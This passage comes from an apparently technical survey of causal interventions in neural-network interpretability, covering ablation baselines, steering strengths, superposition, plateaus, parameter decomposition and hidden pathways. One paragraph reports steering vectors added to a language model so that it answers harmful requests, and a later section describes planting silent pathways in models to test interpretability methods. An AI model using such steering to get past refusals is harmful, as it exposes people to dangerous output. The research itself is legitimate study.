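An ablation supports modularity if it removes only the assigned behaviour, as in the example of erasing "dog". If mean ablation does this, the researcher can say that the behaviour depends on how the feature varies over the dataset used to compute the mean. If zero ablation does this, they can say only that the behaviour depends on the feature's contribution, which might be the same on every input. Losing the behaviour under optimal ablation is stronger evidence that it depends on the feature's variation, because even the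 best constant couldn't preserve it.

The GPT-2 latents studied in *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) come close to passing under zero ablation. Each latent responds to a particular name. When that name was the answer, zeroing the latent narrowed the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong names by 0.67 on average; otherwise it had almost no effect. But with several of these latents zeroed together, the model still answered 98.4 percent of prompts correctly, down from 100 percent. The latents contribute to the behaviour separately, as a modular account would predict, but the model has other ways to get the name right.

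If the assigned behaviour survives mean ablation, the network doesn't need the feature's variation on that dataset, though it may need its average. If the behaviour also survives zero ablation, this suggests that the network can do without the feature's whole contribution. In both cases a backup mechanism may be producing the behaviour, so the feature may still play a part in normal operation.

Zeroing a latent can also have no effect because the latent may already be at zero. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, built a small network with known features and matched them to SAE latents that pointed in nearly the same directions. In a well-trained SAE, 2 of the 22 matched latents never fired when their feature was present, and in a poor one, 17 of the 22 never did. Zeroing these latents changed nothing, but adding some of their directions to the activations still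 changed the right output. In GPT-2 small, one of seven matched latents also never fired when its feature was present. Researchers should therefore report whether a latent was active before concluding that the network doesn't use it.

Even when a latent fires, zeroing it may barely change the output. Guo and colleagues give the example of Gemma-2-9B completing "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Zeroing the latent that a correlation-based method ranked first raised the probability of "Turkish" only from 0.349 to 0.353. Zeroing the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although this changed the activations much less.

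If an intervention changes behaviour that the hypothesis doesn't cover, the feature may have a second function, or the inserted value may have caused the change. Both explanations are possible when the inserted value is a mean that the feature never takes, or when a head is set to zero. If a latent is usually zero, the inserted zero is less likely to be the cause, although it may still be unusual alongside the other latents active on that token. Optimal ablation is a poor way to distinguish between the two explanations because it favours values with small side effects.

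Ablating many latents at once can also lower performance just by changing the activations a lot. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) therefore compares each chosen set with 20 random sets of the same size, matched for how often and how strongly their latents fire. Across 12 combinations of task and SAE type, zeroing the chosen latents lowered accuracy by 4.3 to 82.1 percentage points, in each case more than zeroing the matched random sets did on average.

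## Arbitrary values

Interchange, mean and zero interventions each try only a few values of a feature. The strictest definition of modularity, like strong abstraction, covers every value in the feature's range. Nobody can test infinitely many values one by one, so researchers either prove a result for a whole range or search the range for the value that does the most harm. Most also choose a range narrower than the real numbers.

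### Ranges of values

One such range is the interval from a feature's lowest realized value to its highest. Interventions within this range reveal the problem in the gap network, where F is 0 or 4 and the side term peaks at 2, but not in the low-value network, where F is 1 or 3 and the side term appears only below 1.

Another range runs from zero to the feature's value on the base input. Setting the feature to a value in this range is a partial ablation, because it multiplies the feature's original value by a number between 0 and 1. F fails this test in the low-value network because the range includes values below 1. In the gap network, F fails only on base inputs where it is 4, since there is nothing to ablate when it is already 0.

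If a researcher recodes a single-number feature with a continuous invertible function, that function is either increasing or decreasing, so values between the lowest and highest stay between them and the verdict doesn't change. The range that starts at zero can change, because recoding can move zero. For a feature with several dimensions, a nonlinear recoding can also change which vectors lie between two others.

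If every value in a range has to work, the worst one has to work. With a tolerance ε for small errors, the requirement is

max over b and v in V of |N(b; F ← v) − E(b, v)| ≤ ε.

Random sampling can miss a narrow range of bad values. Gradient ascent, which adjusts v step by step to increase the error, finds bad values more reliably but isn't guaranteed to find them all.

### Normalization

A common component of language models shows how much depends on the range. Many models divide a layer's activations by their root mean square (RMS), the square root of the average of their squares. With two coordinates, the outputs are

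y₁ = a₁ / √((a₁² + a₂²)/2)
y₂ = a₂ / √((a₁² + a₂²)/2)

Suppose a researcher hypothesizes that a₁ controls only y₁. In the state (4, 4), the RMS is 4 and both outputs are 1. Changing a₁ also changes the RMS, and therefore y₂:

| a₁ set to | y₂ |
|---|---|
| 4 (unchanged) | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.13 |
| 2 | 1.26 |
| 0 | 1.41 |
| 300 | 0.02 |

Suppose each coordinate is 2 or 4, equally often and in every combination. Interchange interventions then produce only realized states, but changing a₁ from 4 to 2 still raises y₂ by 0.26, so neither coordinate is exactly modular. Choosing different coordinates wouldn't help, because y₁² + y₂² is always 2 and changing the size of one output therefore changes the size of the other.

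When a₂ is 4, replacing a₁ with its mean, 3, changes y₂ by at most about 0.13, while resampling a₁ can change it by 0.26. The average change is about 0.13 for both methods, because half of the randomly drawn sources leave a₁ unchanged.

Extreme values destroy modularity. When a₁ is 300, y₂ is 0.02 if a₂ is 4 and 0.01 if a₂ is 2, so the second output carries almost no information about the second coordinate. As a₁ grows, the outputs approach (1.41, 0) for any value of a₂.

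A yes-or-no definition that requires exact equality would therefore reject both coordinates under every value set discussed so far. With a tolerance, a coordinate can pass, but whether it does depends again on the value set. At a tolerance of 0.4, a₁ passes the interchange and mean tests but fails the zero test. For a₁ to pass for every real number, the tolerance would have to be as large as the biggest y₂ the network normally produces, and such a test would hardly exclude anything.

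Real layers are much wider, so natural changes to one coordinate barely affect the other outputs. If 4,096 coordinates are all 4, setting one of them to 2 raises the other outputs from 1 to only 1.0001. Setting it to 300 still lowers them to 0.65. For networks with normalization, it makes more sense to report the size of the disturbance over a stated range than to ask whether a feature is modular for all values.

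### Steering with large multiples

Steering is the practice of changing a model's activations to change what it writes, and it often uses values that no input produces. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark of steering methods, describes one version called clamping, which sets a latent of a sparse autoencoder to

z = α · m,

where m is the latent's highest recorded activation and α is a multiple chosen by the researcher. The researcher then decodes the altered latents and adds back the reconstruction error. Any α above 1 goes beyond the recorded values. Grant and colleagues mention experiments that multiply feature values by up to 15. Other methods add a multiple of a direction to the activations and leave the existing value in place.

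Large multiples usually damage more than the target behaviour. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) added vectors to the first 16 layers of Qwen3.5-27B, a language model, to make it answer harmful requests. At strength 1, all 313 answers were coherent, but only one was harmful. At strength 3, only 63 were coherent, and at strength 5, 4 were.

High steering strengths can also weaken the target behaviour. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tried strengths from 1 to 20 on a range of personality traits. The traits became more pronounced at low strengths and then weakened, while coherence and relevance fell steadily towards zero. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) steered a model towards seven types of question. The target type kept becoming more common as the strength rose, but fluency declined at high strengths.

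A steering direction that makes text incoherent is not modular at that strength, because changing coherence isn't part of its assigned effect. It may still be modular at natural values. Equal strengths can also disturb a model by different amounts. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) scaled its interventions to the length of the activation vectors. In a 2-billion-parameter model, these vectors were about 2.5 times as long at layer 24 as at layer 22, and the same settings that worked at layer 22 made the output incoherent at layer 24.

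If activations are pushed to extreme enough values, a network may stop responding to its input. *APEX* (2026) added increasingly strong noise to the activations of image classifiers. The classifiers' outputs converged to a single distribution that no longer depended on the image, much as the outputs in the normalization example approach (1.41, 0).

### Nearly orthogonal features

Normalization isn't the only reason why large changes spread. Language models are thought to represent more features than they have dimensions, an arrangement called superposition, and that many directions can't all be perpendicular. If the network reads each feature by taking the dot product of the activations with the feature's direction, raising feature j by δ changes its reading of feature k by

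δ⟨fⱼ, fₖ⟩,

where fⱼ and fₖ are the two directions, each of length 1. With a dot product of 0.05, a change of 2 in one feature shifts the other by 0.1, which the network might ignore. A change of 100 shifts it by 5.

Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, turned this into a bound on the model's output. They compared the output after an ideal intervention, which changes one feature alone, with the output after the real one. Under their assumptions, the average squared difference is at most

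½‖A‖² · (interference already present + δ²(d − 1)μ).

Here A converts features into outputs, d is the number of features, and μ is the average squared dot product between different directions. If μ is small, a modest intervention stays nearly isolated. But the guarantee weakens with the square of δ, so no μ above zero gives a useful guarantee for every real number.

The Welch bound, a standard result, also limits how small μ can be. It implies that (d − 1)μ is at least d/m − 1 in m dimensions. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf used 65,536 features in Gemma 2 2B, whose activation vectors have 2,304 entries, so (d − 1)μ is at least about 27. Even if the feature directions are arranged to minimize μ, changing one feature by δ typically shifts the reading of another by about 0.02δ.

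Their experiment tested whether interventions are cleaner when features are closer to orthogonal. They trained sparse autoencoders with different penalties on the overlap between directions, inserted each one in the middle of the model, and fine-tuned the model around it. They swapped features for first names while the model solved arithmetic problems. In one example, replacing the feature for "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua" produced a solution about Aquaman that still reached the right answer, 624. A stronger penalty made interventions more isolated without significantly lowering the model's score on a standard set of maths problems.

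This is evidence that training can make a model's features easier to change separately. It is weaker evidence about ordinary models, because the researchers changed the model to suit the features. They also varied the overlap penalty but not the size of the intervention, so the experiment doesn't show the range of intervention sizes over which the isolation holds.

### Responses away from natural activations

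Superposition would do less harm if networks ignored small readings like the 0.1 above, and some experiments suggest that they do. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) rotated activation vectors from an early layer of GPT-2 small in random directions, keeping their length constant. When they started from an activation produced by real text, the model's predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. They found no such plateau around random starting vectors.

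*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) built artificial activations from sparse-autoencoder latents chosen to match the statistics of real activations. These artificial activations lacked the plateaus found around real ones, so matching those statistics does not seem to be enough to produce a plateau.

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus*, took pairs of prompts that differed only in the last token and moved gradually from one prompt's early activation to the other's in GPT-2 Large. For some pairs, the output changed steadily. For others, it hardly changed at first, switched abruptly to resemble the other prompt's output, and then hardly changed again. These plateaus became flatter with each layer and disappeared when the researchers froze the outputs of the feed-forward blocks. They remained in a version of the model without normalization,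 so normalization isn't necessary for them. According to *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024), untrained models have no such regions of stable output, and the boundaries between regions sharpen with training and model size.

These curves bear on a problem from the formal definitions, which is how to interpret a value of 0.3 in a neuron that stores true as 1 and false as 0. If the response is flat from 0 to 0.4, a researcher has a reason to count all those values as false and include them in V. But researchers have to measure the range for each feature, because plateau experiments usually move whole activation vectors and not every pair of prompts produces a plateau. Testing only a very narrow range of values would also be a poor test, because even an important feature can seem to have no effect within a plateau.

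Networks may also be more sensitive to changes along genuine features than along other directions. Heimersheim and Mendel reported that moving towards another real activation had more effect than moving in a random direction, but Heimersheim later lost confidence in this result. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) used better-chosen random directions and found effects that might account for much of the difference.

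Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, used a more careful comparison. They measured how far an activation had to rotate along one candidate feature before it left the plateau, and then how far it had to rotate along a mixture of two. They summarized the result with an exponent p. If two directions are equally sensitive, an equal mixture needs a change

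2^(1/2 − 1/p)

times as large as either direction alone. At p = 2 this factor is 1, and the pure directions have no special status. A higher p means that the network responds more readily to pure features than to mixtures.

For directions that separate matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", the median p in Gemma-2-9B was 2.30, compared with 2.19 for sparse-autoencoder latents and about 2 for three kinds of control direction. The result for matched prompts held in five other language models. The effect is small, because at p = 2.3 a mixture needs a change only about 5 percent larger. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim think the true figure could be higher, because in a toy network with known features p was 3 to 3.4 for the exact directions and 2.3 to 2.6 for slightly wrong ones.

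They see the result as a sign of error correction, in which a network suppresses interference but lets real features through. They also allow that the plateaus could reflect general robustness from training. In preliminary experiments, searching for directions with a high exponent p found some that didn't otherwise behave like features, so measuring p can't replace testing what a feature does.

### Partial ablation of weights

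Parameter decomposition uses the range from zero to the natural value, but applies it to parts of the network's weights. A layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, which these methods write as a sum of simple matrices called subcomponents:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each subcomponent reads one number, v·a, from the activations and writes it along the direction u. Multiplying a subcomponent by a mask m between 0 and 1 therefore scales its contribution to the layer's output.

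Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, trained a small network to predict each subcomponent's causal importance g on each input. The mask is

m = g + (1 − g)r, with r anywhere from 0 to 1.

If g is 1, the subcomponent stays intact. If g is 0, it should be possible to remove any fraction of it, in any combination with other unimportant subcomponents, without changing the output. Training repeats these steps:

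1. Predict g for every subcomponent on an input.
2. Draw each r at random and build the masked weights.
3. Penalize any difference between the masked network's output and the original output.
4. Penalize high values of g, so that as few subcomponents as possible count as important.

A further penalty keeps the sum of the subcomponents close to the original weights.

The method recovered the known mechanisms of several toy networks with small errors. In a network that compressed 40 features into 10 dimensions, the learned directions matched the true ones almost perfectly, and their lengths were within about 1 percent of the true lengths.

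A test that only removed components completely would be too easy to pass. Suppose a researcher invents a separate component for every training input, built to reproduce the network's output on that input alone. Removing all the other components gives the right output each time, although the components don't explain how the network works. Leaving some of the others partly in place exposes the problem, because they interfere with the output.

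Random masks can still miss harmful combinations, so Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues added an adversary in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026). The adversary uses gradient ascent to find the masks that change the output most. The new method, VPD, found about 10,000 active subcomponents in a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. On average, 205 of them were important at any one position in a text.

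Random masks raised the model's prediction loss from 2.71 to 2.84. Masks chosen by an adversary did far more damage, with a KL divergence from the original predictions of 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.84 after 80 and 40.2 after 320. So some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents matter a great deal, and the decomposition fails a strict worst-case test.

Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness than this, but they don't think complete robustness is the right goal. In superposition, thousands of unused mechanisms may each add a little noise, which normally cancels. If 10,000 of them add 0.001 or −0.001 at random, the total is typically about 0.1. An adversary that removes all the negative contributions raises it to about 5, although no single mechanism does anything important. To keep the adversary from tailoring its masks to one input in this way, they make it use the same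 masks for a whole batch. They suggest requiring robustness to the ablations people are likely to perform when studying or editing a model. This is sensible, but the set of values then depends on the purpose.

They also argue that working with weights avoids the need to choose a baseline activation. This is only partly true, because recoding the activations by adding a constant still changes v·a, and therefore how much a given mask removes.

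### Certified circuits

Gradient ascent can find a bad value, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) obtained such proofs for circuits in small image networks. They run the circuit on a reference image and replace all activations outside the circuit with those from another image z. The circuit passes if its output stays within a tolerance of the full network's output for every z in a continuous region, such as all slightly altered versions of given images.

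Every replacement value comes from a possible input in the region, so the values are not arbitrary, even though there are infinitely many of them. All the replacements in one test also come from the same input. The test is therefore a worst-case version of resampling.

They check it by joining two networks into one. The full network processes z and passes its activations to a copy of the circuit, which processes the reference image. A verifier, a program that computes guaranteed limits on a network's outputs, then bounds the circuit's error over the whole region. A greedy search starts with the full network and removes one component at a time, keeping each removal only if the verifier can still certify the result.

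Hadad and colleagues also ran the same search with zero and mean ablation instead of the proof, then checked the resulting circuits over the whole region. The table gives the percentage that passed, the average size of the certified circuits, and the average time needed to find one. Components are neurons for the handwritten digits and image filters for the rest.

| Images | Zero ablation | Mean ablation | Certified | Certified size (zero, mean) | Time, certified |
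|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 46% | 33% | 100% | 65.6 (65.1, 64.1) | 90 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 58% | 56% | 100% | 17.0 (20.0, 19.2) | 12 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 38% | 41% | 100% | 34.3 (32.6, 33.4) | 48 minutes |
| Runways (TaxiNet) | 57% | 63% | 100% | 5.4 (5.8, 5.4) | 3 minutes |

The certified circuits pass by construction, so it is more informative that many of the other circuits fail and that the certified ones need hardly any extra components. But searches with a single constant took less than a second, and current verifiers can't handle the largest models.

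The range of values also affects whether the search finds a circuit with no unnecessary parts. Two components may cancel each other, so that removing either one breaks the circuit but removing both does not. A search that removes one component at a time would keep both. Hadad and colleagues proved that this can't happen if the circuit must also match the network throughout a region of inputs, the replacement values come from a region at least as large, and some input in that second region produces each combination of activations drawn from it. Grant and colleagues identified essentially the same condition as this last one for swaps to stay within realized states, and correlated features violate it.

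## Hidden pathways and attempts to keep the whole state realistic

In the correlated network, swapping F created an unrealized state with an unwanted side effect, so F failed the test. An unrealized state can also let the wrong feature pass. A hidden pathway is a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output under some interventions. If an intervention activates a hidden pathway that pushes the output towards the predicted answer, the test succeeds, and the researcher may credit a feature that the network doesn't use.

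### How an unused direction can pass

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this works in a network with three hidden units. It takes a number x and computes

h = (x, 0, x)
y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + h₃

The output is always x, and h₃ carries it. The unit h₁ also holds x, but it is disconnected, meaning that the output does not depend on it. The unit h₂ is dormant, meaning that it is 0 on every input, but changing it would change the output.

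Suppose a researcher swaps the coordinate along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which mixes h₁ and h₂. The base input is 1, with the state (1, 0, 1), and the source input is 5, with the state (5, 0, 5). The coordinate is 0.71 on the base and 3.54 on the source, so the swap adds (2, 2, 0) to the base state. The resulting state is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5. The researcher would expect this output after swapping the number, even though h₃ still holds 1.

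A swap can change the output only if the coordinate differs between inputs and the direction affects the output. Here the difference comes from h₁ and the effect from h₂, so swapping either unit alone would not change the output.

Language models have room for many such combinations. A feed-forward block in GPT-2 small computes 3,072 hidden activations, and a matrix then turns them into 768 numbers. At least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation space therefore have no effect on anything later.

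Makelov and colleagues looked for the problem in how GPT-2 small handles sentences with two names. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on whether the repeated name came first or second, and later heads use this to choose the other name. Earlier work had found that the feed-forward block in layer 8 did not contribute significantly. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction for the repeated name's position inside that block and another in the residual stream after it. The table gives the average reduction in the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong names, and the share of swaps that changed the answer.

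| What the swap replaced | Reduction in gap | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Block: whole activation | −8% | 0% |
| Block: DAS direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Block: DAS direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual stream: whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream: DAS direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream: DAS direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

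Every direction in the residual stream is connected to at least one later component, so for the last row they removed the part of the direction that does not affect three name-copying heads.

Without its disconnected part, the direction inside the block loses most of its effect, while the direction in the residual stream keeps nearly all of its effect. Makelov and colleagues even found a working direction after replacing the block's weights with random matrices. Random weights contain no learned representation, so a successful swap is poor evidence that the original block contained one. The researchers recommend running DAS in the residual stream, which all information at a given position has to pass through, and checking the results by other means.

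### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". They point out that the small network looks different in other coordinates. If we replace h₁ and h₂ with the mixed direction and the direction perpendicular to it, the output becomes

y = x − x + x.

The mixed direction contributes one copy of x, the perpendicular direction cancels it, and h₃ contributes a second copy. Swapping the mixed direction then looks as legitimate as swapping h₃, because each swap replaces one positive copy of x.

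Makelov and colleagues accept this for the small network. But in a language model, they think the boundaries between components matter, and a change of coordinates would have to mix a feed-forward block with the residual stream to make the block's direction look genuine. They also doubt that strong contributions often cancel almost exactly. Their argument implies that such a pair of directions exists in every unused block between two components that communicate, and it would be surprising if all those blocks took part in the computation. The result with random weights supports them on this point.

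Wu and colleagues also argue that removing the disconnected part of a direction is a bad test, because it would reject h₃. The direction of h₃ is (0, 0, 1), and removing the part that doesn't affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that swapping along this vector moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5. But the vector's length is 0.45, and a swap replaces the whole coordinate only if the length is 1. Rescaling the vector to length 1 gives an output of 5. The mixed direction also gives 5 after the same removal and rescaling, because the network has a single output and the part of any direction that affects it points along (0, 2, 1). The test therefore can't distinguish good directions from bad ones in this network. GPT-2's block has 768 outputs, so the same argument doesn't apply there.

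Their more general point doesn't depend on that calculation. Natural activations vary in many directions that later layers ignore, so a direction the network really uses may well have a disconnected part.

The two groups also interpret the GPT-2 numbers differently. Wu and colleagues conclude that DAS found nothing, because the intervention changed only 4.2 percent of answers. They add that the gap can halve without changing the answer, as when the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a task, and that three with effects this large would together reliably change the answer. Both groups agree on where the model represents the name's position. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, DAS reached about 70 percent accuracy in the residual stream and 4 percent in the block.

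In a further experiment on facts, Makelov and colleagues used DAS to make GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Wu and colleagues have the stronger argument about this experiment, because each direction was trained and tested on a single pair of facts. Its success is therefore consistent with an algorithm that returns the source's answer, and the direction may not work for any other pair.

A definition that allows only realized states would exclude the mixed direction, because no input produces (3, 2, 1). But this definition is too crude, because it would also exclude h₃. Swapping h₃ alone gives (1, 0, 5), which no input produces either, since h₁ and h₃ are always equal.

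### Harmless and pernicious departures

Grant and colleagues call a departure from natural activations harmless if it lies in directions that the later computation ignores. If f is that computation, a change δ is harmless when

f(h + δ) = f(h) for every natural state h.

The state (1, 0, 5) differs from the natural state (5, 0, 5) only in h₁, which does not affect the output, so the difference is harmless.

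A new combination can also be harmless when later layers don't depend on the exact size of a feature. Suppose feature B is 1 when another feature is low and 3 when it is high, and later layers use only the sign of B. Copying B = 1 into an input where the other feature is high creates a combination that no input produces, but B is still positive, so the output doesn't change.

Grant and colleagues stress that whether a departure is harmful depends on what the researcher claims. The suspicious state (3, 2, 1) differs from (5, 0, 5) by (−2, 2, −4). This difference also leaves the output unchanged, because 2·2 − 4 = 0. The departure is harmless if the researcher wants to know how the output depends on the whole hidden layer, but misleading if the researcher wants to know which unit carries the number.

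They call a departure pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway and so undermines a claim about how the network normally works. Their example has four activations, h₁ to h₄, and three units:

u₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
u₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)
u₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The score is u₁ + u₂ + u₃, and a positive score means class A. There are two natural states in each class:

- **Class A:** (1, 0, 1, 0) scores 0.25 through u₁, and (0, 1, 1, 0) scores 0.5 through u₂.
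- **Class B:** (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) both score 0.

The unit u₃ is 0 in all four states. To turn class B into class A, the researcher adds the difference between the class averages, which is

(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) − (0, 0, 1, 0.5) = (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| Class-B state | After adding the difference | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
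| (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both inputs are now classified as class A, but only (0, 0, 1, 0) reaches that class through the silent unit. The other input activates u₁, which also detects a natural class-A state.

Grant and colleagues suggest checking such a result by moving the altered state to the nearest mixture of natural class-A states. If the effect disappears, they take this as confirmation that it came from the departure from natural states. In this example the check doesn't distinguish the two inputs. Both altered states move to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which scores 0, so the effect disappears even for the input that never used u₃. The check fails because the network doesn't classify this point, the average of the two class-A states, as A.

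Interchange interventions, which copy in realized values instead of adding an average difference, can also activate u₃. For example, copying h₁ from (1, 0, 1, 0) and h₂ from (0, 1, 1, 0) into (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (1, 1, 1, 0), and u₃ becomes 1.

### Changes that appear only in other contexts

An intervention can also look clean in the contexts a researcher tries and cause trouble in others. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change. They extend the network with a context value c and three class scores:

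A = u₁ + u₂ + 0.5u₃
B = 0.25
C = u₃ + c − 1

The network outputs the answer with the highest score, and outputs A if A and B tie for highest. After the intervention on (0, 0, 1, 0), u₃ is 0.5 and the other units are 0. A and B both score 0.25, and C scores c − 0.5. The network outputs A, as intended, if c is below 0.75, and C if c is above 0.75. On natural inputs u₃ is 0, so the network can't output C unless c exceeds 1.25. A researcher who tested only contexts with c near 0 would not see this difference.

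A modular feature has to work on every base input, but no experiment can try every context. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend testing interventions in varied contexts and reporting any departures outside the ignored directions.

### Planting hidden pathways in language models

In a real model, nobody knows which successful interventions worked through the wrong mechanism. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, avoided this problem by adding hidden pathways themselves. They ran 1,405,500 interventions on GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B, across 928 configurations.

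One task was to choose between "he" and "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that". The other was to choose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet". Each planted unit computes

ReLU(w·x − t),

where x is the input to a later feed-forward block, w is a chosen direction, and t is slightly higher than w·x on any of the test prompts. If w·x never exceeds 3 on the prompts and t is 3.2, the unit is silent on all of them but reaches 1.8 when an intervention raises w·x to 5. Each configuration had 24 such units. Liu and Chen sent their output to one of four places:

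- **Silent:** new units that push directly towards an answer or another word.
- **Hijack:** one existing neuron.
- **Distributed:** 64 existing neurons.
- **In-range:** 128 existing neurons, each kept within its natural range, so that only the combination of values is unusual.

The researchers can switch the pathways off, so they know which interventions depend on them. They label an intervention a wrong-mechanism success if it gives the predicted answer but the answer flips once the pathways are off.

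#### Distance is a poor warning sign

An obvious way to spot such successes is to measure how far the altered activation is from natural ones. Liu and Chen rated several measures by the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen genuine success. Guessing would give 0.5.

On the pronoun task, the distance to the nearest natural activation and the distance to a flat surface fitted through nearby natural activations both scored between 0.21 and 0.46 in every model. Scores below 0.5 mean that the wrong-mechanism successes tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change alter the decision, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger change. Neither measure scored above 0.62 on either task. Another distance measure and a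 procedure from Grant and colleagues sometimes did better, but not consistently.

So the size of a departure poorly predicts whether it matters. This fits the small networks, in which (1, 0, 5) is harmless even though it is 4 away from the nearest state with the same output. A tiny change, however, could activate a unit just below its threshold.

#### Clamping later neurons

Liu and Chen's own test looks at what happens after the intervention:

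1. Record the range of each later feed-forward neuron on natural prompts with the same answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1 percent at each end.
2. Run the intervention again, and force every neuron that leaves its range back to the nearest end of it.
3. Measure how much of the model's preference for the answer disappears, as a fraction of its typical preference on natural prompts.

If the decision relies on neurons outside their normal ranges, clamping should remove it. For the silent, hijack and distributed pathways, this test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 in every model. Liu and Chen treat these results as a sanity check, because they built those pathways to produce the kind of activity that the test detects. In the silent case, clamping nearly switches the pathway off, and they had defined the right answer as the result of switching it off.

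The in-range pathways are a harder test. For example, two neurons may each reach 1 on natural prompts but never both at once, and clamping each one separately leaves both at 1. On these pathways, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. Moving each layer's activations towards nearby natural combinations before clamping raised the score to between 0.73 and 0.85 in both Pythia models and on Qwen's verb task. On pronouns, the score reached only 0.57 in GPT-2 and 0.48 in Qwen, which is close to guessing.

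#### DAS finds the shortcuts

Liu and Chen then trained DAS on models with planted pathways. For the silent, hijack and distributed pathways, the table gives the share of DAS successes in which planted pathways supplied more than half of the model's preference for the answer. For the last column, they barred DAS from the 32 main directions of variation and from the direction it had found in the original model.

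| Model | Pronouns | Verbs | Pronouns, main directions barred |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 90–95% | 0.2–7% | 100% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 17–26% | 76–89% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 46–47% | 92–98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 47–76% | nearly 100% |

DAS is trained only to produce the right answer, so nothing in its training favors the model's own mechanism over an easier shortcut. With in-range pathways, the share on pronouns was much lower, between 6 and 25 percent. When Liu and Chen barred the main directions, DAS still succeeded on 8 to 26 percent of pronoun examples, mostly through the planted pathways.

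A high interchange intervention accuracy can therefore come from the wrong mechanism. These results don't show how often this happens in practice, because Liu and Chen made the shortcuts strong enough to be useful. Results from a single configuration are also unstable. When Liu and Chen reran one GPT-2 configuration on different hardware, the number of successes that came from the wrong mechanism fell from 246 of 1,024 to 66 of 853.

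#### Models without planted pathways

To look for natural cases, Liu and Chen ran the clamping test on the unmodified models. They flagged a success if clamping removed more than the model's typical preference on a natural prompt. With whole-activation swaps, average differences and ordinary DAS, they flagged at most 0.8 percent of successes in any model or task, and none in Qwen.

Barring DAS from the main directions didn't change this in GPT-2 or Pythia. In Pythia-6.9B, with the largest direction and the original DAS direction barred, DAS succeeded 2,232 times across three tasks, and the test flagged none of those successes. This supports Wu and colleagues, since a swap that works outside the main directions may be using a genuine signal that extends beyond them.

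In Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, the test flagged 49 of 154 successes on verbs and 10 of 71 on pronouns under the same restriction. All of them came from interventions on the last token and involved neurons that are normally active but had left their usual range. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates, because without a planted pathway they can't confirm that the model never uses the mechanism. Later layers can also react to the clamping itself and exaggerate its effect.

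The low rates elsewhere are reassuring only for some kinds of pathway. In the planted models, the same threshold caught 80 to 94 percent of wrong-mechanism successes through silent, hijack or distributed pathways, but at most 2.6 percent of those through in-range pathways, which use unusual combinations of ordinary values. In-range pathways could therefore be common in unmodified models without this test detecting them. The test also covers only feed-forward neurons at the last token, so it would miss a pathway that runs through attention.

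### Requiring a realistic complete state

These problems suggest a fifth choice of value set, which allows only values that leave the network in a realistic complete state. The value set then depends on the base input:

V(b) = the values v for which setting F to v on b gives a state that some input produces.

If interventions may only produce exactly natural states, they can't activate a pathway that is silent on all natural inputs. But under this rule, a feature that never varies separately from the others passes without being tested. Researchers have therefore tried looser rules that keep states close to natural ones, usually by letting other coordinates change too.

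#### Training towards natural states

Grant and colleagues add a penalty to DAS called the counterfactual latent loss. Suppose a swap should leave one variable at u and another at w. The researcher finds natural inputs with those two values, averages their activations to get a target h*, and penalizes the difference between the altered activation ĥ and the target:

L = ½‖ĥ − h*‖² − ½cos(ĥ, h*).

The first term is half the squared distance, and the second rewards vectors that point the same way. In a repeat of the Alpaca experiment on prices, small amounts of this penalty brought the altered activations closer to natural ones without lowering accuracy.

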